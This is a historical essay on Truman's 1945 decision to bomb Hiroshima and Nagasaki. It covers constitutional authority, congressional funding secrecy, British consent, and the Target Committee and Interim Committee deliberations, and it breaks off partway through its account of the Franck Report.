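# Truman's 1945 decision to use atomic bombs: authority, advice, moral dispute and accountability

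## The war with Japan, the bomb and the new president

On 6 August 1945 an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki. By the usual estimates the two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. Japan announced its surrender within a week of the second attack, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The attacks went ahead under the authority of Harry S. Truman, who had been president for less than four months. Historians and philosophers still argue about whether the bombs ended the war, whether anything could justify using them, and how much of the decision was Truman's.

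### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, a secret programme run by the US Army with British and Canadian partners, built the bombs. The bombs used nuclear fission. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. If enough of the material comes together fast enough, it explodes.

Major General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the work in September 1942. Groves (1945) explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the hard part was obtaining the fissile material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so only physical methods can separate it. Plutonium, the alternative, has to be made in a reactor. The planners expected at least one method to fail, so they built plants for several at once.

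The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Most of that paid for the uranium plants and their town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee ($1.19 billion), and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington ($390 million). The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons, cost $74 million. Brookings puts spending up to August 1945 at about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $31.5 billion for all the other bombs, mines and grenades the United States bought in the war. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

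The Manhattan Project produced two kinds of bomb. In the gun type, a short cannon fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. In the implosion type, a shell of high explosive crushes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Groves thought the gun design was too reliable to need a full-scale test, but the implosion design did need one. The United States would later drop the gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and the implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

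The American effort to build an atomic bomb began out of fear of Germany, not Japan. Scientists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the news alarmed physicists who had fled Europe for the United States. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* recounts that German science and industry seemed capable of building a bomb, and that Germany opened a formal uranium programme in April 1939. Leo Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt a duty to warn the American government, and Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. It took more than two months for Roosevelt to hear the case. According to the Department of Energy, he replied on 19 October 1939 that he had set up a committee.

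Germany turned out not to be a serious competitor in the race for the bomb. By the middle of 1941 German researchers had grown pessimistic about building one, partly because a miscalculation had led them to rule out graphite for their reactors. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, they were still trying to start a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi had done in Chicago in December 1942. The Allies could not know this during the race. In late November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission code-named Alsos, which followed the armies across Europe, found strong evidence at Strasbourg that the Germans had not got past research. The Allies' last fears of a German bomb ended only in April 1945, when they captured most of the German uranium.

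The project lost its original purpose just as it neared success. Groves reported on 23 April that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of making one. He drew no conclusion from this about whether the project should continue. "The target is and was always expected to be Japan," he wrote. "Always" is too strong, since the Army Air Forces had targets in both countries in mind when they formed their atomic bombing unit in December 1944. But nobody in high office seems to have thought that the bomb was for Germany alone. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* says that the programme's single purpose was to build a bomb before the Germans could, and that no responsible official questioned that it would be used. That last statement rests on later testimony from Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, who was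 defending the bombings in 1947, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Los Alamos director, who spoke in 1954.

### Japan in the spring of 1945

Japan had by then effectively lost the war but was still fighting. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of 1946, found that by March 1945 the Japanese fleet was sunk or immobile, much of the army was cut off overseas, and the economy was beginning to break down. On 1 March the Japanese command decided to send no more supplies to its troops outside the home islands. Submarines, aircraft and mines had destroyed much of the shipping that supplied Japan's troops and economy. Its merchant fleet shrank from 5.25 million tons in 1941 to 1.56 million in March 1945 and about 557,000 by August. Hunger was spreading, and the 1945 rice harvest was the worst since 1909.

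American forces had been destroying Japanese cities wholesale for five months before the first atomic bomb fell, and any judgment of the atomic attacks has to take this into account. High-altitude raids on particular factories had achieved little, and much Japanese manufacturing took place in small workshops and private homes, so General Curtis LeMay sent his B-29 bombers in low, at night, with incendiaries. The raid on Tokyo of 9–10 March killed an estimated 100,000 people and destroyed sixteen square miles of the city. LeMay's command went on to firebomb more than sixty other cities. Estimates of civilian deaths in air raids before Hiroshima range from about 183,000 to more than 200,000.

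Japan still had men willing to die, and its air force had turned to kamikaze attacks, in which pilots flew their planes into ships. The Strategic Bombing Survey counted 2,550 such missions between October 1944 and the end of the Okinawa campaign. Of these, 475 scored hits or damaging near misses, and they sank about 45 vessels. Japan had another 5,400 kamikaze planes in reserve when the war ended.

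The Americans based their idea of an invasion of Japan on the battle for Okinawa, an island 340 miles from the mainland. The battle lasted from 1 April to 22 June. The National WWII Museum's *Okinawa* gives American losses as 12,520 killed or missing and 36,631 wounded, the highest of any Pacific campaign. About 110,000 Japanese soldiers and conscripted Okinawans died, as did perhaps 100,000 civilians, as much as a third of the island's population. In June Truman told his commanders that he hoped to avoid an "Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other".

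His commanders were nonetheless preparing to invade. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) describes their plan, which took no account of the bomb. The plan called for a tighter blockade and heavier bombing through the summer and early autumn, a landing on the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November 1945, and a landing on the main island of Honshu in the spring of 1946. Army intelligence put Japanese strength in July at about five million men, slightly under two million of them in the home islands. How many Americans an invasion would have killed has long been disputed.

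The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, meaning that Japan had to give up without negotiated terms. Roosevelt had announced the demand in January 1943. Its main difficulty was that it left open the future of the emperor, whom the Japanese state held sacred. Even some American officials were uneasy with the phrase. In July 1945 Stimson advised against repeating it needlessly in the public warning to Japan, since each repetition made it harder for the Japanese to admit openly that further war was futile.

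### Truman learns of the bomb

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Truman, vice president since January, took the oath that evening. He knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb project. He had not belonged to the small group that set its policy, although Henry Wallace, his predecessor as vice president, had. As a senator, Truman had led an investigation into war spending. When his inquiries came near the project's plants, Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. The War Department had told seven members of Congress about the project to secure continued funding, but Truman was not among those Groves listed by name.

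Stimson mentioned the atomic bomb project to Truman soon after he became president, but did not raise it again for nearly two weeks. On 24 April, he explained in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (Stimson, 1945) that he had held back because of the pressure Truman was under, but that Truman now ought to know "without much further delay". They met the next day. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) notes that Groves also came, entering by a back way to avoid reporters.

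The meeting took at most 45 minutes, and the two visitors brought very different papers. Groves's 23-page paper covered the physics, the factories, the security rules, the agreements with Britain, the supply of uranium, foreign rivals, the patents and the accounts. Its timetable had the first gun-type bomb ready about 1 August and the second before the end of the year. If the test went well, an implosion bomb could follow every ten days from late August. Groves expected each implosion bomb to have the force of no more than 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, but the one dropped on Nagasaki had the force of about 21,000 tons, by Burr's figures.

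Stimson's three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) contained hardly any engineering. He began by saying that within four months the United States would in all probability have a bomb that could destroy a whole city. America's monopoly could not last, he argued, because scientists in many countries knew parts of the process and cheaper methods would come. A small nation, or even a group, might then build such a weapon in secret and overwhelm a much larger power within days. Given the state of the world's moral development, he warned, "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". He thought no existing system of international control would be adequate, and a new one would need rights of inspection that no state had ever granted. Having led the way, the United States carried "a certain moral responsibility" for any disaster that might follow. But if it could solve the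 problem of the weapon's proper use, it might help to secure world peace.

It is unclear how much of this Truman took in. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much unfamiliar material so quickly. More than ten years afterwards, Groves recalled that the president had interrupted constantly and complained that he did not like to read papers, and that Stimson had replied that it was a big project and they could not put it more concisely. Wellerstein treats Groves's late recollections with suspicion. The papers are firmer evidence, and in them neither man asked Truman to choose whether to use the bomb. Groves wrote as though its use on Japan were settled, while Stimson wrote about the world after the war. Even the Interim Committee, which Stimson proposed at the end of his memorandum, was meant to prepare for the end of secrecy, and only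 later did it also advise on how to use the bomb.

### From the briefing to the surrender

Just under sixteen weeks separated that meeting from Japan's acceptance of the Allied terms.

- 25 April: Stimson and Groves brief Truman.
- 8 May: The war in Europe ends with Germany's surrender.
- 1 June: The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning of what it is.
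- 16 July: At 5.30 in the morning the project explodes a plutonium device on a steel tower in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test. Groves (1945), in *The Test*, reports success beyond anyone's most optimistic expectations. Truman is in Potsdam, outside Berlin, to meet Stalin and Churchill.
- 25 July: General Thomas Handy, acting chief of staff of the Army, signs the strike directive, the order that authorises the atomic attacks.
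- 26 July: The Potsdam Declaration, a public ultimatum, calls on Japan to surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction". It does not mention an atomic bomb.
- 6 August: Hiroshima.
- 8 August: The Soviet Union declares war on Japan, and attacks Japanese forces in Manchuria within hours.
- 9 August: Nagasaki. At a conference that night Emperor Hirohito comes down in favour of surrender, on the understanding that the throne survives.
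- 10 August: Japan's offer reaches Washington. Truman tells his cabinet that he has given orders to stop the atomic bombing.
- 14 August: After an exchange over the emperor's position, Hirohito decides again for surrender, and Japan accepts the Allied terms. Its representatives sign the formal surrender on 2 September.

### Counting the dead

Nobody knows how many people the bombs killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, traced nearly every published estimate and found that they cluster around two sets of figures. The lower set, about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki, comes from American military and government studies of the 1940s. The higher set, about 140,000 and 70,000, comes from a 1977 re-estimate by Japanese and international scientists. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which studies the survivors, gives 90,000 to 140,000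 for Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 for Nagasaki, in a table reproduced by the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga.

The death estimates differ mostly because no one knows exactly how many people were in the two cities. The American investigators used school records and other sources to work out what share of people had died at each distance from the explosion, then applied those rates to the population. But the official population figures missed many people, including commuters and Korean forced labourers, whom the scientists of the 1970s tried to include in their estimates. Stafford Warren, the doctor who led the Manhattan Project's own count, told Congress he was embarrassed that he could offer only a guess. The totals also depend on the cut-off date. Most estimates stop within a few months of the bombings, so they include people who died of burns and radiation sickness that autumn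 but leave out those who died of cancer years later.

Wellerstein warns against averaging the low and high death tolls, because the two counts are incompatible and their average is no more likely to be true than either. He also notes that writers who think the bombs were necessary tend to use the low figures, while writers concerned with the victims tend to use the high ones. An argument that works with only one set of figures is probably weak. Even by the low figures, tens of thousands of civilians died in the two cities.

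### Four questions about the decision

Arguments about Hiroshima often confuse four separate questions. Legality is whether the law in force at the time permitted the act. Legitimacy is whether a person or body had the right to make the decision, regardless of its merits. Truman's claim to legitimacy rests on elected authority, which is power held by someone who was elected to the office or, like Truman, succeeded to it under rules that voters accept. Moral justification is whether destroying two cities was right, or at least permissible, given what people knew in August 1945. Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Answering yes to one question does not settle the others. For example, a president may have the right to give an order that is gravely wrong, and one who gives the right order may never have to defend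 it to anyone who can punish him.

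## Who had the authority to order the bomb's use

In his memoirs, Truman wrote that the "final decision of where and when" to use the bomb was up to him, a passage reprinted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*. Louis Morton, an Army historian, agreed, writing in a 1957 study for the U.S. Army that Truman relied heavily on his advisers but that the decision was "his and his alone". Truman could certainly have stopped the attacks, but his authority to order them depended on the Constitution, Congress, the voters and a promise to Britain, and other men exercised much of it for him.

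### The commander in chief

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the army and navy. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft Constitution in 1788, described this as only the "supreme command and direction" of the forces, since only Congress could declare war or raise armies. Even that narrow reading lets the president choose weapons and targets in a war already under way. Truman therefore did not need to ask Congress before bombing Hiroshima, just as Roosevelt had not asked before LeMay firebombed Tokyo.

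Congress declared war on Japan on 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with one dissenting vote across both houses. Its resolution directed the president to use the country's entire military forces and the government's resources to carry the war to a successful end, and it placed no limit on weapons. In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson gave the standard account of why such backing matters. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his actions, expressly or by implication. Truman had that authorisation for the war against Japan, though not for the steel seizure, and it is the strongest part of the case that he had the authority to order the bomb's use.

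No statute dealt with atomic weapons, and Congress could hardly have passed one while their existence was secret. On 6 June 1945, Stimson told Truman that the Interim Committee was still considering domestic legislation, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Even the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 contained nothing about using the weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Because no statute restricted Truman's use of the bomb or reserved the decision to him, he could legally leave it to the Army, as he left the choice of cities for the incendiary raids.

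The president's authority to command under Article II does not allow him to break the laws of war. Whether the attacks broke those laws is a separate legal question.

### A president by succession

Truman was elected vice president and became president when Roosevelt died, with as valid a claim to the office as any elected president. In July 1944 the Democratic convention dropped Henry Wallace, whom party leaders thought too far to the left, and picked Truman for vice president on the second ballot. In November he and Roosevelt won about 53 per cent of the popular vote and 432 of the 531 electoral votes. Americans vote for the two offices as a pair, so nobody could vote for Roosevelt without also voting for Truman. When a president dies, the Constitution passes his powers to the vice president, and six vice presidents had already succeeded that way.

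Truman's mandate from voters was weaker. People who voted for Roosevelt in 1944 were backing his conduct of the war, and few can have thought they were choosing the next president. Some party leaders did, because they could see how ill Roosevelt looked. In March 1944 a cardiologist had found that his heart was failing, but the White House kept this from the public. Gallup found in June 1945 that 87 per cent of Americans approved of Truman, but this was goodwill towards a new president in wartime. Truman did not run for president himself until 1948.

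No one could have voted for or against the atomic bomb in November 1944, because neither the voters nor Truman knew of it. Voters never approve military operations in advance, and nobody thinks the Normandy landings were illegitimate because their date was secret. The bomb is a harder case because, although voters in 1944 knew that their government was bombing cities and could have objected, they did not know that it was building a weapon that would let a single aircraft destroy a city.

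### What Congress paid for

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law. Until 1944 the Manhattan Project drew on funds that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. By early that year its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to find without help from Congress. According to a history of wartime counterintelligence hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Roosevelt told Stimson to brief the leaders of both parties with the help of General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research. On 18 February they met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. Stimson went over the project's history and cost, Bush described the bomb's likely power, and Marshall explained its place in the strategy for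 winning the war. In June four senators heard much the same. All seven legislators promised to support the project and keep it secret.

The leaders put the money under a heading called "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote about the episode in 2024, puts the sum at $800 million. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she said she had read the floor debates in both houses and found no real discussion of what the bill contained. In remarks quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), the historian Barton Bernstein attacked her article for its errors and for presenting as a discovery what scholars had mostly known for years, but his criticism does not refute the basic account.

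Members of Congress who asked questions learned little, and Truman was one of them. In June 1943 the staff of his Senate committee on war spending wrote to the War Department about a plant at Pasco, Washington, near the Hanford works. Stimson telephoned him on 17 June. In the transcript in Stoff's *Manhattan Project* (1991), Stimson calls the plant part of "a very important secret development", and Truman interrupts to say that he needs to hear no more. Truman explained that his committee had heard of machinery leaving a plant in Minneapolis for the new one and could not understand why. Stimson assured him that the purpose was "unique", and Truman ended the inquiry without learning what it was.

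Truman's committee seems to have returned to the subject. Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that the committee would soon investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, and the Office of Censorship got the article withdrawn. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, recalled that the committee had once "made up its mind" to visit Pasco and that the War Department had refused.

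Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) describes another awkward legislator, Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee who had heard rumours of waste and wanted to see the plants. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a closed subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several questions. Engel now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Either Patterson was asking Congress for money without being able to explain what it was for, or he was misleading the committee that controlled it.

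Stimson and John Taber, another Republican on the committee, persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a visit to some of the project's outlying sites. In May 1945, with Truman's approval, Groves guided Engel, Taber and three other members of the committee around Oak Ridge for two days. They came home satisfied that the public's money had been well spent. No group of senators saw any of the plants until after Japan surrendered.

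In *Ex parte Endo*, a December 1944 case about the detention of Japanese Americans, the Supreme Court held that Congress can approve a policy by funding it, but only if the appropriation plainly shows that Congress meant to grant the particular power in question. A lump sum for a general programme does not show this, so the votes for "Expediting Production" did not approve anything about atomic weapons. Truman did not need such approval, because the declaration of war was enough. But the votes are poor evidence that the people's representatives consented to the bomb, since only a handful of them knew what the money was for.

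### What Roosevelt left behind

Roosevelt had kept the decision to build the bomb for himself. On 9 October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without his authorisation, which he gave on 28 December 1942, according to Atomic Archive. He left no comparable order on using the bomb. In their last conversation about the project, on 15 March 1945, he and Stimson discussed what effects the bomb would have but, according to the U.S. Army study, not whether to drop it.

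The nearest thing to an instruction on using the bomb is a short memorandum that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York. They rejected telling the world about the project in order to reach an international agreement on it. They wrote that when a bomb was ready, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They added that Japan should receive a warning that the Allies would repeat the bombardment until it surrendered. They also agreed that Britain and the United States would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* highlights Churchill's distrust of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been pressing both leaders for openness.

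"Might perhaps" falls well short of an order. The two leaders treated use against Japan as likely, but they left the decision open and asked for more thought. The passage also does not clearly call for a warning before the first bomb, though people sometimes suppose it does. A warning that a bombardment will be *repeated* could also be given after the first one.

In any case, the memorandum can hardly have guided Truman's officials, because they had no authenticated text after Roosevelt's death and Stimson had to ask the British for one. He received a photograph of it with Churchill's note *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Roosevelt's own advisers had been uneasy about his atomic policy. Less than two weeks after Hyde Park, Bush and the chemist James Conant wrote to Stimson about the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Two historians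 whom Burr cites trace that paper to Bush and Conant's worry that Roosevelt believed Britain and America could keep a monopoly. Truman inherited a project with great momentum and an expectation that the bomb would be used, but no decision that bound him.

### Britain's consent

One of Roosevelt's promises limited Truman politically, but not legally. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic work. They agreed that neither country would use the weapon against the other, use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", or pass information to others unless both agreed (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* concludes that in 1945 the president did not have unilateral authority to use the bomb. That describes the agreement correctly, but Roosevelt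 had signed it in secret and never sent it to the Senate, and no American court would have enforced it against his successor.

Britain gave its consent at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, which supervised the partnership. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson announced his government's agreement to the use of the weapon against Japan. Wilson added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with Truman at Potsdam, and the committee took note. The extracts published by the State Department contain no British conditions about targets, timing or warning. Britain gave its consent twelve days before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb.

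On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed to advise Stimson that it favoured revoking the clause requiring British consent. Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan two weeks later, so revocation was no longer needed for the attacks, and the clause remained in force until January 1948. Churchill never objected, so it remains unknown whether a British refusal would have stopped the attacks.

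### From the president to Groves

Roosevelt ran the project through committees. From late 1941, a Top Policy Group was responsible for broad policy. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for scientific information, its members were Bush, Conant, Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. Roosevelt formally headed the group but never took part, according to Anders (1988) in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*. Wallace was the only elected member who did. Below this group, a Military Policy Committee made up of Bush, Conant and two military officers gave day-to-day guidance.

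Groves was officially the Military Policy Committee's executive officer, but he took over more and more of its decisions and went directly to Stimson and Marshall whenever he thought it necessary. He kept a small headquarters, gave many of his instructions orally and had no secretariat to record what his superiors decided.

In the 1980s, the Department of Energy wanted to know which president had approved the Trinity test. Anders, one of its historians, searched Groves's files and found no single document that answered the question. He did find that Stimson and Groves had met Roosevelt for a little over half an hour on 30 December 1944, mainly because they feared that Britain had passed atomic secrets to France. Roosevelt also approved two progress reports, one of them nearly five months old, in which Groves had written that a full-scale test would "probably be desirable". Anders thinks it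 unlikely that they discussed the test. He found less evidence for Truman, who read about the test at his April briefing and did not object. Anders counts that as approval. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

On 25 July, Stimson formally approved the plan for the atomic attacks, but Truman approved nothing in writing, according to The President and the Bomb. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Marshall wrote to Groves that the next bomb was not to be used "without express authority from the President", an instruction he would not have needed to give if the rule had already existed.

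This kind of delegation was lawful, because presidents command through their subordinates and no law required Truman's signature. The declaration of war and his succession to the presidency were also lawful. The voters' consent supported his right to hold the office and to fight the war, but it did not extend to a weapon they had never heard of. The appropriations, the Hyde Park memorandum and the Quebec Agreement all depended on secrecy. There were good military reasons for that secrecy, and it did not take away Truman's right to give the order. But it meant that, outside the executive branch and the British government, almost nobody in a position to challenge the order knew about it.

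## The advice given and the objections raised before Hiroshima

The men who advised on the atomic bomb in the spring of 1945 spent far more time on how to use it than on whether to. Groves wanted to know which cities to bomb. Stimson wanted help planning for when the bomb became public, and his committee treated the bombing of Japan as one item among many. Some insiders objected, including the Army's chief of staff, an under secretary of the Navy and several dozen scientists in Chicago. Most of them objected to the choice of target or the lack of a warning rather than to any use of the bomb, and very little of what they wrote reached Truman.

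### The Target Committee

Groves set up the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, to recommend which Japanese cities to bomb. It met in late April, on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, and on 28 May at the Pentagon. Twelve men attended on 10 May. Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, was the senior officer. The scientists included Oppenheimer, the mathematician John von Neumann, the British blast expert William Penney and Joyce Stearns, a physicist who had surveyed the possible targets.

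According to the Target Committee's summary (1945), Stearns had looked for important targets in "a large urban area of more than three miles in diameter" that a blast could damage effectively and that were unlikely to be attacked before August. Groves, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014), explained the last condition by saying that an undamaged city would allow the Americans to assess the bomb's effects accurately. LeMay's bombers were quickly destroying such cities, so the committee needed the air force to leave some untouched.

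The air force was willing to reserve five targets. The committee gave its top grade to Kyoto and Hiroshima, followed by Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura, with the port of Niigata last. Kyoto had a million people, and industries were moving there from bombed cities. The committee also thought that because Kyoto was an intellectual centre, its people were "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. Hiroshima had an army depot and a port where troops embarked, but the committee was just as interested in its size, which meant the bomb could wreck a large part of the city, and in its hills, which would probably focus the blast.

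The committee wanted the first attack to have the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan and to be spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. Members considered the emperor's palace in Tokyo, which was the most famous target but had the least strategic value. They decided not to recommend it and left the question to those who set military policy.

Under the heading "Use Against 'Military' Objectives" (the quotation marks around "military" are in the original), the summary records the committee's agreement that any small, strictly military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage. The stated reason was that a badly aimed bomb might otherwise be wasted. This rule also excluded isolated bases and fortresses, and it relied on damage to the surrounding city to give the bomb an effect even if it missed the military target.

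Members also discussed sending incendiary bombers after the atomic bomb, which would probably have paralysed the city's firefighters. They preferred to wait until the next day, to avoid radioactive clouds and to photograph the atomic bomb's damage before the incendiaries added to it. Oppenheimer's main recommendations on radiation concerned the safety of American aircrews. The summary records no discussion of whether to attack a city at all, which Groves had not asked them to consider.

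The committee's advice went to Groves. The summary of its meeting was so secret that most of those present received no copy, and Truman was not on the distribution list. He dealt with the choice of cities later, through Stimson, who insisted on removing Kyoto from the target list.

### Marshall's doubts

On 29 May, the day after the committee's third meeting, Marshall discussed the bomb with Stimson and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, who wrote a memorandum of the conversation. Marshall suggested that the first target might be purely military, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a result, the United States could name several manufacturing areas, tell people to leave them and then destroy one, without revealing in advance which one. He wanted a clear record of warnings to offset the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such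 force" (quoted in Burr).

Marshall would have bombed a military base first and given civilians a chance to get away. This was close to the opposite of the Target Committee's plan, though he was not arguing against using the bomb. His plan seems to have gone no further. He attended the Interim Committee's long meeting two days later, and the notes do not show him proposing it there.

The History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015) describes Marshall as the only high-level official whose doubts about using the bomb on cities are on record from before Hiroshima. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Stimson told Truman on 6 June that he was uneasy about bombing whole urban areas, though he was mostly concerned about the incendiary raids. He feared for America's reputation and worried that the air force would leave no suitable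 target for the atomic bomb. Bernstein, whom Burr cites, thinks Marshall and Stimson were caught between an older morality that forbade the deliberate killing of noncombatants and a newer one that accepted something close to total war.

### The Interim Committee

The Interim Committee had more standing than any other group that advised on the bomb, although its formal task was to study wartime controls and publicity and to recommend arrangements for postwar research, legislation and control. Stimson created it in early May, with Truman's approval. It was called "interim" because a permanent body would eventually replace it.

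Stimson chaired the committee, and his assistant George Harrison took his place when he was away. James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State, was the president's personal representative. The other members were Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy; William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state; and three scientific administrators, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four physicists with leading positions in the project advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Marshall and Groves attended some meetings but were not members.

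The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes of eight Interim Committee meetings between 9 May and 19 July 1945. The committee settled its advice on using the bomb at three of them, on 31 May, 1 June and 21 June. On 19 July, three days after the Trinity test, it was discussing a future programme of research (Interim Committee, 1945).

Two men who attended the meetings later played down the committee's part in the decision. Groves said its purpose was less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, went further in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), recalling that Stimson did not ask the members' opinion on using the bomb because he considered that a matter for himself and Marshall to take to the president.

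Arneson was speaking 44 years after the event, and his notes from 1945 show the committee giving such an opinion. The two accounts are compatible, because Stimson let the members discuss the question and welcomed their agreement but did not think he needed it. In *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), a reprint of his *Harper's* essay, he called the committee's function "entirely advisory" and said that he had reached similar conclusions independently.

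### Lunch on 31 May

The meeting of 31 May ran from ten in the morning until a quarter past four, with an hour for lunch. The members and the Scientific Panel discussed future weapons, secrecy, the Soviet Union, the bomb's likely effect on Japan and what to do about "undesirable scientists". Oppenheimer favoured a free exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test.

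Over lunch on 31 May, the group discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese, which Lawrence suggested might persuade them to surrender. *The Interim Committee Report* gives the objections that the bomb might fail to explode, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Stimson wrote in 1947 that the committee had "carefully considered" a demonstration and a detailed warning, although the discussion on 31 May took up only part of the lunch hour.

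In the afternoon the discussion turned to targets. Stimson summed up the general view that the United States could give no warning and should not concentrate on a civilian area, but should make a deep impression on as many inhabitants as possible. According to the notes that Burr quotes, Conant then suggested, and Stimson agreed, that the ideal target was an important war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses".

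This formula let the committee say that it was aiming at a factory while ensuring that the bomb would kill the people who lived around it. The committee's condition about civilians restricted only how it described the target. The members knew that families lived in the workers' houses. Bernstein calls the choice an uneasy endorsement of "terror bombing", and the term seems accurate because the plan needed the houses for its effect.

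On 1 June the committee met four industrialists from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, the companies that had built the project's plants. They strengthened its belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building such plants. The committee then agreed, unanimously by Stimson's account, to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning. It added that the final choice of target was essentially a military matter.

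Stimson's published version of that recommendation differs slightly. He wrote of a "dual-target plant" near "houses and other buildings most susceptible to damage", leaving out the workers. He also added in brackets that the warning meant one about the nature of the weapon.

Stimson passed this advice to Truman on 6 June, telling him that the committee wanted the bomb kept secret until it was used on Japan, and wanted it used as soon as possible and without warning. The Army did not follow all of the advice. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge in the city centre rather than a war plant.

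### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton returned to Chicago and on 2 June told his scientists what the Interim Committee had concluded, which made many of them unhappy. Their laboratory had designed the reactors that made plutonium, and with most of that work done they had time to think about what came next. As the fear of a German bomb receded, many of the project's scientists had begun to worry about the post-war world instead (Byers 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the Chicago laboratory decided to produce a "second opinion".

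Seven scientists produced the Franck Report. Their chairman, James Franck, was a German émigré with a Nobel Prize in physics. The group included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report. Stearns, who had surveyed the cities for the Target Committee a month earlier, also signed it.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that America's monopoly would last a few years at most, and that the Soviet Union was bound to find uranium somewhere in its territory. Stimson had also told Truman in April that the monopoly could not last. According to the report, a larger stock of bombs would not make the United States safe, because an enemy could strike first and American industry and population were concentrated in a few big cities that were easy to target. Unless governments scattered those cities across the countryside, the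 only real protection would be an international agreement enforced by inspections.

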